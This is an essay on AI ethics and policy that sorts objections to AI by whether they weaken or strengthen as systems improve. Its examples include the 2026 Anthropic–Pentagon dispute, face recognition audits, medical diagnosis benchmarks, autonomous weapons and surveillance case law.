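# Which objections to AI deployment grow as systems become more capable

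## Objections that fade with competence and objections that grow with it

People object to artificial intelligence because it makes mistakes, intrudes on private life, or gives its owner too much power over others. Making a system more accurate partly answers the objection about mistakes but may strengthen the one about power. Anyone who wants to ban a use of AI, or to allow it once the technology is good enough, therefore needs to know whether better technology would weaken the objection or strengthen it.

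A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, involved one objection of each kind. American defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained publicly why it kept them on February 26, 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

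Amodei refused to support fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop, because today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In the same statement, he acknowledged that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. Engineers could in principle remove this objection by making the systems reliable enough. Anthropic was still giving the same reason in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

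The objection to mass domestic surveillance, by contrast, grows as models become more capable. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and no agency had the staff to piece them all together. Amodei argued that powerful AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. The day after the statement, he told CBS News, in *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that bulk analysis of purchased data was legal but "just never useful before the era of AI". A better model makes this analysis more useful, so further engineering on the model will not meet the objection.

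The government mostly did not dispute either reason. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected instead to letting any company dictate terms for operational decisions, as Matt Ford reported in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic in a private meeting that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Parnell called the surveillance illegal and Amodei called it legal, which cannot both be true of the same practice. Beatrice Nolan, in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026), suggested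 that the two sides might be using "surveillance" and "autonomous" to mean different things.

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on one, finding that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News, the majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The district court had found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the government has deployed it in a national security system, and that the two restrictions exist only in the contract. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,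 and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Samuel Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely.

Objections have to be sorted individually rather than by use, because a single use of AI will usually attract several. In the CBS News interview, Amodei split the worry about autonomous weapons in two. One part was reliability, since a weapon might shoot a civilian or its own side. The other was oversight. He imagined an army of 10 million drones under one person or a small group, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no". He later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders, where professionally trained humans are more likely to object. The worry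 about oversight grows as drones improve, because drones have to work before anyone could use them to seize power. Surveillance also raises a reliability problem. Anthropic had warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

### Where the division comes from

The idea predates the dispute. In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a 2019 talk at MIT, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sorted AI applications into three groups and attached a different ethical concern to each. He spent most of the talk attacking products that do not work.

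| Kind of task | Examples | Narayanan's view of its accuracy | Ethical concern on the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Face recognition, deepfakes, diagnosis from medical scans | At or above human level, and rising fast | "because of high accuracy" (for face recognition and deepfakes) |
| Automating judgment | Detecting spam or hate speech, grading essays | Improving, but never perfect | "in part because some error is inevitable" |
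| Predicting social outcomes | Reoffending, job performance, terrorist risk | Hardly better than a simple formula | "amplified by inaccuracy" |

Whether two photographs show the same person is a factual question, so with enough data and computing power a machine will learn to answer it. Narayanan expected face recognition to keep getting more accurate, "and that's exactly why we should worry". Reasonable people disagree about whether particular posts are hate speech, and no fact settles the matter, so some decisions will look wrong to somebody however good the software is. The useful question then is what recourse people have when a platform wrongly takes down their post.

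Narayanan thought predictions of social outcomes were limited because nobody can see the future. His main evidence was a contest, part of a collaboration of 457 researchers, in which entrants tried to predict how children's lives would go from about 13,000 facts on each of a large set of families. The best models barely beat a regression on four variables. He also cited a study of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS used 137 facts about each person and was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of prior offences was right 67% of the time.

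In this last group, better predictions would weaken the complaint that a court is jailing people on little more than a guess. But if Narayanan is right, better predictions are not coming, so an objection that improvement would answer can stand for decades. He presented his claim as one that evidence could overturn, and his own evidence predates current models. In a later talk at MIT, he still put the accuracy of pretrial risk tools below 70%. He also still held that mass surveillance with face recognition "works really, really well" and that this is part of the harm. According to *How to spot real value in AI*, Seb Murray's report on the talk, Narayanan would have a buyer ask whether a tool works as claimed and whether it could do harm even if it does.

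The technology analyst Benedict Evans raised much the same two questions in 2019. In *Face recognition and AI ethics*, he recalled that when relational databases spread in the 1970s and 1980s, people worried about what would happen if the systems failed because of bad data or built-in prejudice. They also worried about what would happen if the systems worked and governments and companies used good data for bad ends. Evans saw both worries return with face recognition.

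Evans also explained why a working system troubles people who accept the same activity done by hand, a question Narayanan's slides don't cover. American courts have limited police use of GPS trackers on suspects' cars, though officers may still follow a suspect in person. The federal firearms agency holds gun records but may not keep them in a searchable database. In each case the law allows an activity when it is laborious but restricts it when a machine makes it easy. Evans thought this reaction was not always justified, because some discomfort comes only from novelty and people get over it.

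### Four classes of objection

"Better" can mean two things here. *Competence* is how well a system does the task it has been given, for example how rarely it misidentifies a face. *Capability* is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do at all. Amodei's reliability argument concerns competence, and his surveillance argument is mainly about capability, since joining up a whole population's records is a task that no earlier software could do. With either sense in mind, objections fall into four classes:

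- A *shrinking objection* weakens as the system gets better, other things equal. The fear that a drone will mistake a civilian for a soldier belongs here.
- A *growing objection* strengthens as the system gets better, other things equal, like the fear that a few people will command an army that never refuses an order.
- A *constant objection* has a force that does not depend on how well the system performs. Someone whose photographs a company used without permission to train a face matcher has the same grievance whether the matcher is good or bad. The view that no machine should ever decide to kill a person is another case.
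- A *turning objection* weakens with improvement up to some point and strengthens after it, or the reverse.

These claims describe how objections change as systems become more capable, not how strong the objections are. An objection that fades with competence can still be decisive today, and one that grows may start out negligible.

### Kinds of error

Critics who complain of "mistakes" may mean different kinds of error. A *false positive* is a case the system wrongly flags, such as a match to the wrong person, and a *false negative* is a case it should flag but misses. A false positive can put an innocent person in a police cell, while a false negative leaves a wanted person free, so the two errors affect different people.

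Operators can choose to some extent between false positives and false negatives. A face matcher scores how alike two faces are, and the operator sets a *threshold*, the score above which the system reports a match. Raising the threshold cuts false positives but adds false negatives. Evans described publicity stunts in which someone trains a system on mugshots alone, sets the confidence level low, submits a politician's photograph, and announces that the software has matched the politician to a bank robber. He thought these stunts were unfair tests of the technology but useful warnings, because real buyers will make the same errors in good faith. A more competent system, in the sense meant here, produces fewer false negatives at the same rate of false positives, which changing the threshold cannot do.

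The *base rate*, the share of examined cases that really are what the system looks for, also matters. When police cameras scan a crowd that contains very few wanted people, most matches can be false even if the software rarely makes mistakes.

### Adding up the harm

A rough formula separates the ways in which improvement can raise or lower the total harm a system does:

H = N × (e × L + s × P)

Objections that fade as a system becomes more competent mostly concern the harm from its errors, which depends on the share of uses that go wrong and the average loss from each error. Objections that grow concern the harm that successful uses do to the people the system is used on, which rises with the share of uses that succeed. They also concern the number of uses, because people tend to use a tool more once it works.

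Suppose a face recognition system makes one error per 1,000 scans and the police run 1 million scans a year, which produces 1,000 errors. Developers then cut the error rate to one in 10,000. Pleased with the results, the police put the system on many more cameras and run 50 million scans a year. The system now makes 5,000 errors a year, five times as many as before, because use grew fiftyfold while the error rate fell only tenfold. Total errors rise whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

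The second term can far outweigh this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an error causes its victim 100 units of harm and that every correct scan causes the person scanned 1 unit, because it adds an entry to a permanent log of where they have been. In the early system, errors account for 100,000 units and correct scans for 999,000. In the improved one, errors account for 500,000 and correct scans for 49,995,000. Total harm has risen about 46 times, while the share that comes from errors has dropped from 9% to 1%, so an objection based only on misidentification would now cover about a hundredth of the harm.

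Harm can also rise with accuracy even when the number of uses stays the same. If every use either succeeds or goes wrong, then s = 1 − e, and the average harm per use is P + e × (L − P). When an error does more harm than a success (L > P), as with a system that unlocks a phone, fewer errors mean less harm. When a success does more harm than an error (P > L), fewer errors mean more harm. An example is a secret police force that uses face recognition to find dissidents. A false negative leaves a dissident free, and a false positive jails someone else in the dissident's place, so the average error does less harm than the average success, and each gain in accuracy makes the system worse for the people it targets.

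The same arithmetic can produce a turning objection. Once cameras cover every street, N can't grow much more. If the error rate then falls again, to one in 100,000, the 50 million scans yield 500 errors. Errors have risen from 1,000 to 5,000 and then fallen to 500, while the software improved at every step.

The formula does not establish that use expands when errors fall, which is a question for evidence. L can also change. The appeals judges' fear of a model shutting down in mid-operation gains weight as the armed forces come to depend on the model, since losing a tool that nobody relies on does little harm. H adds up harm person by person, which suits wrongful arrests much better than it suits Amodei's 10 million drones. He worries that so few people would control so much force, which is true before the drones have fired on anyone.

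### Two conditions on the test

Changes in laws, courts and working habits can undo either kind of objection, though asking whether an objection grows or fades as systems improve assumes that these stay fixed. Amodei says that mass surveillance with purchased data is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. If Congress required a warrant for such purchases and agencies obeyed, the objection would be much weaker, however good the models became. He told CBS News that this was Congress's job and that a private company arguing with the Pentagon was not a long-term solution. His later essay proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation, an institutional answer to the worry about drones that never refuse orders.

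Institutions can also reduce the harm that errors cause. Evans describes a fault in Hertz's systems that reported rented cars as stolen and led to customers' arrests. One driver fared better because the officer who stopped him knew that databases can be wrong and had the authority to check. The officer's knowledge and authority lowered L without any improvement in the software.

The other condition concerns benefits, which H omits. The competence that makes a system more dangerous in some hands also makes it more useful, so even if an objection grows, the benefits may grow faster and outweigh it. Evans took examples from the share prospectus of Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company whose customers include more than 100 Chinese cities. The listed uses include identifying confused elderly people who have forgotten their name and address, and controlling who may enter a kindergarten. Better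 recognition helps with these uses, and it also helps a government track its critics. Amodei weighed the benefits differently in his two cases. He told CBS News that domestic mass surveillance "does not help the U.S. catch up with its adversaries", and he ruled it out. He was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons, because adversaries may one day have them.

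## The view that better systems answer the objections

Many engineers and commentators think that most objections to AI weaken as systems improve. They see a wrong diagnosis or a false arrest as a fault to fix, and they argue that banning the technology over such faults would mean keeping an older method that may well be worse.

### People make mistakes too

On this view, an AI system should be judged by whether it does more harm than the person who would otherwise do the job. A hospital that turns down a diagnostic system will still get diagnoses wrong, because its doctors make mistakes. If the system makes fewer, banning it means more patients die. In criminal justice, a ban could send innocent people to prison, since eyewitnesses can pick the wrong face out of a line-up. Elizabeth Nolan Brown took this view of medicine in Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests*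 (2026), writing that AI could do more to assist doctors "if we let them".

The best current example is a study Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Most earlier tests of medical AI were multiple-choice and gave the facts of the case in advance. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, dismissed that format, saying "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

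The researchers therefore built a test that works more like a consultation, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*. The test-taker starts with a few lines about the patient that don't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to make a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program holds the full case file and releases facts on request. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. A "judge" program then scores the answer from 1 to 5 against the true diagnosis, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinicians who decide together what to ask next.

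MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. At face value, a hospital that relied on such physicians alone would get 53 of every 100 emergency diagnoses wrong, compared with 20 for the system. The comparative argument allows for the system's errors because the physicians would make 33 more.

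A ban would probably do less harm than the gap on hard cases suggests. A general physician who met one of these cases would normally call in specialists, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) pointed out that the study did not include specialists working together. The emergency cases are better evidence because they are closer to ordinary work. But both sets were simulations, so we can't tell from either whether patients would have recovered faster or lived longer.

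Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported a similar result in April 2026, with an OpenAI model matching and often outperforming doctors. Their tests included real patients whom an emergency department had already treated, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently.

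Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors, but the comparison also has to include doctors who consult the system, since a hospital can choose that option. If doctor and system together do better than either alone, the argument supports using the system but not removing the doctor.

### Criticism leads to repairs

Supporters of this view can welcome critics, because developers learn what to fix from complaints about errors. The history of one audit supports their view. In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The products were from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company whose prospectus Evans quoted.

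Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test sets were missing errors, since about 80% of the faces in one and 86% in another were lighter-skinned. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted the faces by sex and by a dermatological scale of skin type. In *Gender Shades* (2018) they reported that the products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Error rates were 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 0.7% to 12% for darker-skinned men.

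Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
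|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Microsoft removed more than nine tenths of its errors on darker-skinned women, and IBM removed about half. Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in 2018 as the other three companies had a year earlier, which suggests that public criticism drove the repairs more than general progress in the field did. However, the first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The second audit reused the photographs from the first, so some of the gain may not carry over to other faces. Repair is still a common response to such findings. For example, Britain's Home Office bought a new algorithm after tests found bias in police face searches.

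This kind of repair depends on outsiders being able to test the system. Buolamwini and Gebru could do so because the companies sold access to their products online. No outside researcher can buy access to a classified targeting system, so its faults may last much longer.

### Robots that obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has worked on military systems, applied the comparison with human error to war. The philosopher Nathan Wood sets out Arkin's case at length in *The Problem with Killer Robots* before arguing against its conclusion. Soldiers harm civilians by mistake, but also out of anger, fear or a desire for revenge, none of which a robot feels. Arkin expects armed robots would still kill innocent people, but less often than soldiers do, and only by mistake.

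The case rests partly on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted to harming a noncombatant unnecessarily, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels.

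A robot also has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a distant figure holding what may be a rifle has to decide quickly whether to shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can go closer and find out whether the figure is a child with a toy gun, since the army risks losing only a machine.

Arkin's argument depends on factual assumptions that it cannot establish. Robots must take in information faster and more accurately than soldiers, aim better, and tell fighters from civilians. Their developers must keep human prejudices out of the training. Commanders must also let the robots be cautious, which they may be reluctant to do with expensive equipment.

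Telling fighters from civilians is probably the hardest of these. In a 2015 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, the political scientist Heather Roff wrote that machines could at best recognise things like heat signatures, shapes and sensors on uniforms. Recognition software has improved enormously since then. But Roff also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "combatant" is "not a visual category", a problem that better cameras do not solve. In a civil war, someone without a uniform becomes a legitimate target by taking part in the fighting, and what counts as taking part can be unclear. In Narayanan's terms, the task is partly one of judgment, so some error will probably remain.

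The philosopher Erich Riesen sets a lower bar in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. Riesen would require autonomous weapons only to match the average record of human-controlled systems, such as drones, in following the laws of war. Replacing the pilots would then spare them guilt and trauma even if it saved no civilians. Testing would have to show whether a machine can meet this standard, and Riesen thinks a ban now would remove the chance to find out. Amodei held a similar position on autonomous weapons.

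### Shared and opposed interests

So far we have assumed that a correct result is a good one. In diagnosis that is nearly always true, because the doctor and the patient both want the right answer. If the Boston study confirms the simulation results, the objection that MAI-DxO makes mistakes will be much weaker, and refusing to use it will be hard to defend on safety grounds.

Whether a better system answers an objection depends on how it is used, though, and the software can be the same in both cases. Suppose an insurer runs a diagnostic system on applicants' records to find illnesses they don't know they have, and then refuses to cover them. The insurer wants a correct result, which would leave the applicant worse off than a wrong one would.

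More accurate police cameras help some people and harm others. A passer-by who looks like a wanted man wants the camera to be accurate, as the police do, so better software answers the passer-by's objection. The wanted man hopes the camera will miss him, so better software makes his position worse. Concluding that the improvement is good overall requires a further premise, that the police ought to catch him. Few people would dispute that premise if he is wanted for murder, but it is false if he is wanted for criticising the government. Audits like *Gender Shades* cannot establish it. Megvii cut its error rate on darker-skinned women by more percentage points than Microsoft or IBM did, which made its product fairer but did not settle what its customers should use it for.

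Riesen makes the corresponding premise for war explicit by defending autonomous weapons only for use in just wars. A robot that never broke the laws of war could still help an aggressor conquer a neighbour. Riesen also considers the worry that governments will start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers die in them. He replies that the same worry applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. That is a fair point against singling them out. But if the worry is sound, it is a growing objection, because a government with better robots would lose fewer soldiers in a war it started.

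Wood argues that Arkin's premises count against lethal robots even in a just war. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Soldiers often have to kill because holding back would put their own lives at risk. An expendable robot with perfect aim has much less need to kill, so the better it is, the weaker the justification for making it lethal. Wood doesn't object to autonomous weapons that disable people without killing them, and Riesen also thinks nonlethal ones are morally better. So even if engineers met all of Arkin's conditions, this would support nonlethal robots rather than the lethal ones he set out to defend.

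### Whether the dispute is really about the law

In response to the example of the government's critic, defenders of the view argue that if the police use accurate cameras to enforce a bad law, the fault lies in the law. They say people who object should campaign to repeal it rather than hope for less accurate cameras.

This reply seems right where citizens can change the law and their only complaint is that the law punishes something it should not. Inaccurate cameras are a poor defence against a bad law, since they let murderers escape along with dissidents and get uninvolved people arrested.

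This view is much less convincing where citizens can't change the law. A dissident under a dictatorship can't repeal the law against dissent, and neither can a foreign company deciding whether to sell the dictator a face recognition system. But the company can refuse the sale, and a more accurate system gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

The reply also does not address objections to how the police enforce a law that everyone supports. Theft should be illegal, but most legal systems do not let the police search every house in a city for stolen goods. The objection to such a search would stand even if the officers never accused an innocent person, because they would still have gone through everyone's home. Roff gives a starker case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate. An armed aircraft that identifies a suspect in peacetime cannot make an arrest, so it can only kill the suspect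 or do nothing. Unless the suspect is an imminent threat to someone's life, killing violates the right to life and the right to a fair trial, even if the aircraft has found the right person and every country punishes the crime.

A defender could correctly answer that the dispute is still about law, since limits on searches and on killing are also laws. But the law in this sense includes rules on when the authorities may use the machine. Many critics of police face recognition are asking for such rules, which are still needed when cameras become more accurate.

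## The view that the harm comes from systems that work

In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog call for a complete ban on police use of face recognition because they think rules on its use would not be enough. They count wrongful arrests among the harms. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for robbery in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for almost 30 hours. But Selinger and Hartzog think problems would remain even if the software never made a mistake. They think accurate software "might even be more dangerous", because officials would find it irresistible and use it more often.

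Williams came to a similar view. He wrote that even if the technology became accurate, he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database, or officers at their door because a camera had recorded them at a protest.

### The argument for a ban

A camera can photograph the faces of a whole crowd from a distance without anyone noticing, whereas an officer normally needs a person's hand to take a fingerprint. Faces are also hard to hide, since covering them attracts more suspicion than covering hands. Governments already hold photographs with names attached. By 2020 the FBI could search about 640 million pictures, including driver's license and passport photos, but had only 145 million fingerprint records. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, had copied another three billion images from the internet without asking the people in them. Because the cameras are already installed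 too, a government that wants to identify everyone in public has little left to buy except the software, and its success depends largely on how good that software is.

Selinger and Hartzog's last argument is about habit, and it leads them to oppose even uses that most people like. American law protects privacy largely where people can reasonably expect it. In *Privacy Nicks* (2024), Hartzog, Selinger and Johanna Gunawan argue that this standard protects less as people get used to being watched. They call a small intrusion with little immediate risk, such as spectacles with a built-in camera, a "nick". A large and sudden one, such as Clearview's database, is a "chop". Lawmakers sometimes act against chops but almost always ignore nicks. People who have used their faces to unlock a phone, board a flight and pay for groceries object less when the police start scanning a street, and a judge who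 asks how much privacy they expect will find they expect less. Software that works well drives this process, since few travellers would put up with a face scanner that kept rejecting them.

In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), Selinger and Hartzog reject the usual compromise of letting people opt in, arguing that individuals cannot judge the risks and that anonymity in public is partly a collective interest. Hartzog later concluded in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that only prohibition is enough.

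The points about faces, databases and cameras are hard to dispute, and they support strict limits. The case for a total ban also depends on the claim about habit, for which the evidence is mixed. Security cameras once caused outrage, and now few people notice them. But Selinger and Hartzog's own survey lists 13 American cities and towns that had banned their agencies from using face recognition by August 2020, when millions of people were already unlocking phones with their faces. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down the system that recognised users in photographs. Familiarity sometimes produces a backlash, and in those cases a rule short of a ban, such as a warrant requirement, may last.

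### Making a harmful system fairer

Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, supports a near-total ban for a different reason. *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019) compares the technology to a material that has a few specialised uses, such as powering space probes, but is too toxic for anything else. The paper likens using faces to confirm people's identity online to heating houses with plutonium, because safer methods can do the job. Stark thinks face recognition, like plutonium, is toxic because of its structure. The software turns faces into numbers to compare and sort them, which is also how racial classification has worked for several hundred years. Stark would therefore call it "irredeemably discriminatory" even if it mapped every face perfectly. Stark thinks a tool to help people with impaired sight might be allowable under strict regulation.

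This is a constant objection, and it is harder to accept than Selinger and Hartzog's. A phone that checks whether a face belongs to its owner doesn't sort anyone by race. Stark answers that software cannot tie measurements to a person without comparing and ranking, but ranking photographs by similarity is not ranking people by worth. The argument is stronger against products that label faces by race or sex. The plutonium comparison doesn't depend on this argument, because it requires only the premise that the harms of general use far outweigh the few good uses.

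If the harm comes from systems that work, audits like *Gender Shades* look less helpful. In their December 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued that bias is a social problem that better data cannot solve, and that apparent success can make matters worse. In their view, designers who improve recognition of women of color help perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification" and expose minorities to more of both. They also thought the work on bias drew attention away from whether to build the systems at all. A company can admit to bias and announce each reduction as a victory without ever having to discuss that question.

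Events in 2020 count against the claim about attention. That June, IBM left the face recognition business, Amazon stopped selling the technology to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law before selling it to them. Raji and Buolamwini had audited all three companies. Protests against police violence were the immediate cause, so the audits can have been only part of the reason, but they clearly did not stop people from demanding bans. Selinger and Hartzog cite the audit findings in arguing for a ban. None of this bears on the claim that repair can make matters worse.

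Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin satirized that claim in *A Mulching Proposal* (2019). A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, uses social media data and photographs to find old people with few friends, then sends drones to collect them and grinds them into food. The researchers audit the algorithm for fairness and find that it selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but only 1.1% of white non-binary people. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the neglected groups. The rate for those white men stays at 44.6%, while every other group's rises to between 41% and 57%. The researchers record an improvement in fairness, although the average selection rate across the 30 groups in the tables has risen from 9% to 50%.

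They then make the system accountable by giving each victim ten seconds to object, after which a human operator reviews the case. For transparency, the drone reads out the variables behind the decision. The company now meets all three standards that the field of algorithmic ethics had adopted, but still kills people for food. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which Keyes and Hutson also co-wrote, updates the satire. The new company trains its model to match each community's preferences about whom to kill, and counts a smaller gap between the preferred and actual rates as better alignment.

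The satire shows that a system can be fair, accountable and transparent and still be monstrous, so those standards are not enough. It does not show which real systems resemble the invented one. Hardly anyone wants pensioners turned into food, but most people want the police to find murderers, so a critic of accurate police cameras still has to explain what is wrong with the cameras working well.

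### How friction protects people

Part of the explanation is that surveillance used to be expensive. *Friction* is the cost, delay and labour that limit how often anyone uses a power. It restrained the police without any legislation, and better technology removes it. In the formula for total harm, friction keeps N, the number of uses, low.

In the 1980s the US Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it considered tracking that technology had made easier. Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but for different reasons. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the officers' physical interference with the car. Justice Samuel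 Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but also agreed with Alito that the length mattered.

Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. The police would have done it only in an unusually important case, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was watching them this way.

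Alito gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, valuing an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and excluding equipment purchases.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit on foot with five agents | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
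| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The GPS figure covers four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the device, plus a $40 service fee. For the price of following one suspect with five cars, the police could track 770 suspects by GPS or 6,160 through Sprint. Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of the people needed to analyze all this tracking data. Amodei worries that AI now removes this cost too.

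Friction is a better safeguard than inaccuracy because it does not stop the police from pursuing serious crimes. They could still spend $184,800 on a murder suspect but would not spend it on someone who had merely attended a meeting. However, friction gives the least protection to the people a government most wants to watch, such as Martin Luther King Jr., whom the FBI spied on despite the high costs.

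Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule for courts: if a new surveillance technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Beepers cut the cost of covert pursuit by a factor of only about 2.5, which fits the court's tolerance of them in the 1980s. Four weeks of tracking by beeper cost almost 300 times as much as by GPS. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also compares each technique only with the previous generation, so two successive fivefold cuts would make surveillance 25 times cheaper without either one breaking the rule.

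The court went further in *Carpenter v. United States*. The FBI had obtained phone company records that placed Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, at 12,898 points over 127 days, according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2018). Nobody had touched his property, so Scalia's reasoning in *Jones* did not apply. The court still held that obtaining the records was a search and generally required a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed how cheap and easy the method was compared with older ones. The records also let the police trace a person's movements from before they suspected anything, which no team of agents could do.

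In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this protection to a much shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a Virginia bank robbery had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 meters of the bank in the half hour before and after the robbery. They then narrowed the list to three people, including Okello Chatrie. The court held, six to three, that acquiring his location data was a search. Macdonald (2026) pointed out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that the ruling does not ban such requests.

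### Perfect enforcement

Friction also limits how often the state punishes people. *Perfect enforcement* means detecting or preventing every breach of a rule, and several legal scholars have argued that a legal system should fall short of it.

Jonathan Zittrain discussed an early example in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). After a jury found that EchoStar's video recorders infringed TiVo's patent, a federal judge in Texas ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in boxes that customers already had at home. A company that controls its devices remotely can do this with one command, whereas no court would have sent officers into all those homes. Zittrain also pointed out that limits on searches had hindered prosecutions for heresy and sedition, which protected people from bad laws that had not yet been repealed.

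Christina Mulligan asked in *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) when the state should use such technology. Michael Rich examined prevention in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), with examples such as a car that will not move for a drunk driver. Prevention and detection have different effects on bad laws. Virginia police arrested Richard and Mildred Loving in 1958 because the state banned interracial marriage, and their appeal led the Supreme Court to strike down such bans in 1967. If a machine had prevented every such marriage, there would have been no offence to prosecute, and opponents would have needed another way to challenge the ban in court. Perfect detection would have produced more test cases, but the state would also have punished every couple in the meantime and deterred others whose example might have shown their neighbours that such marriages did no harm.

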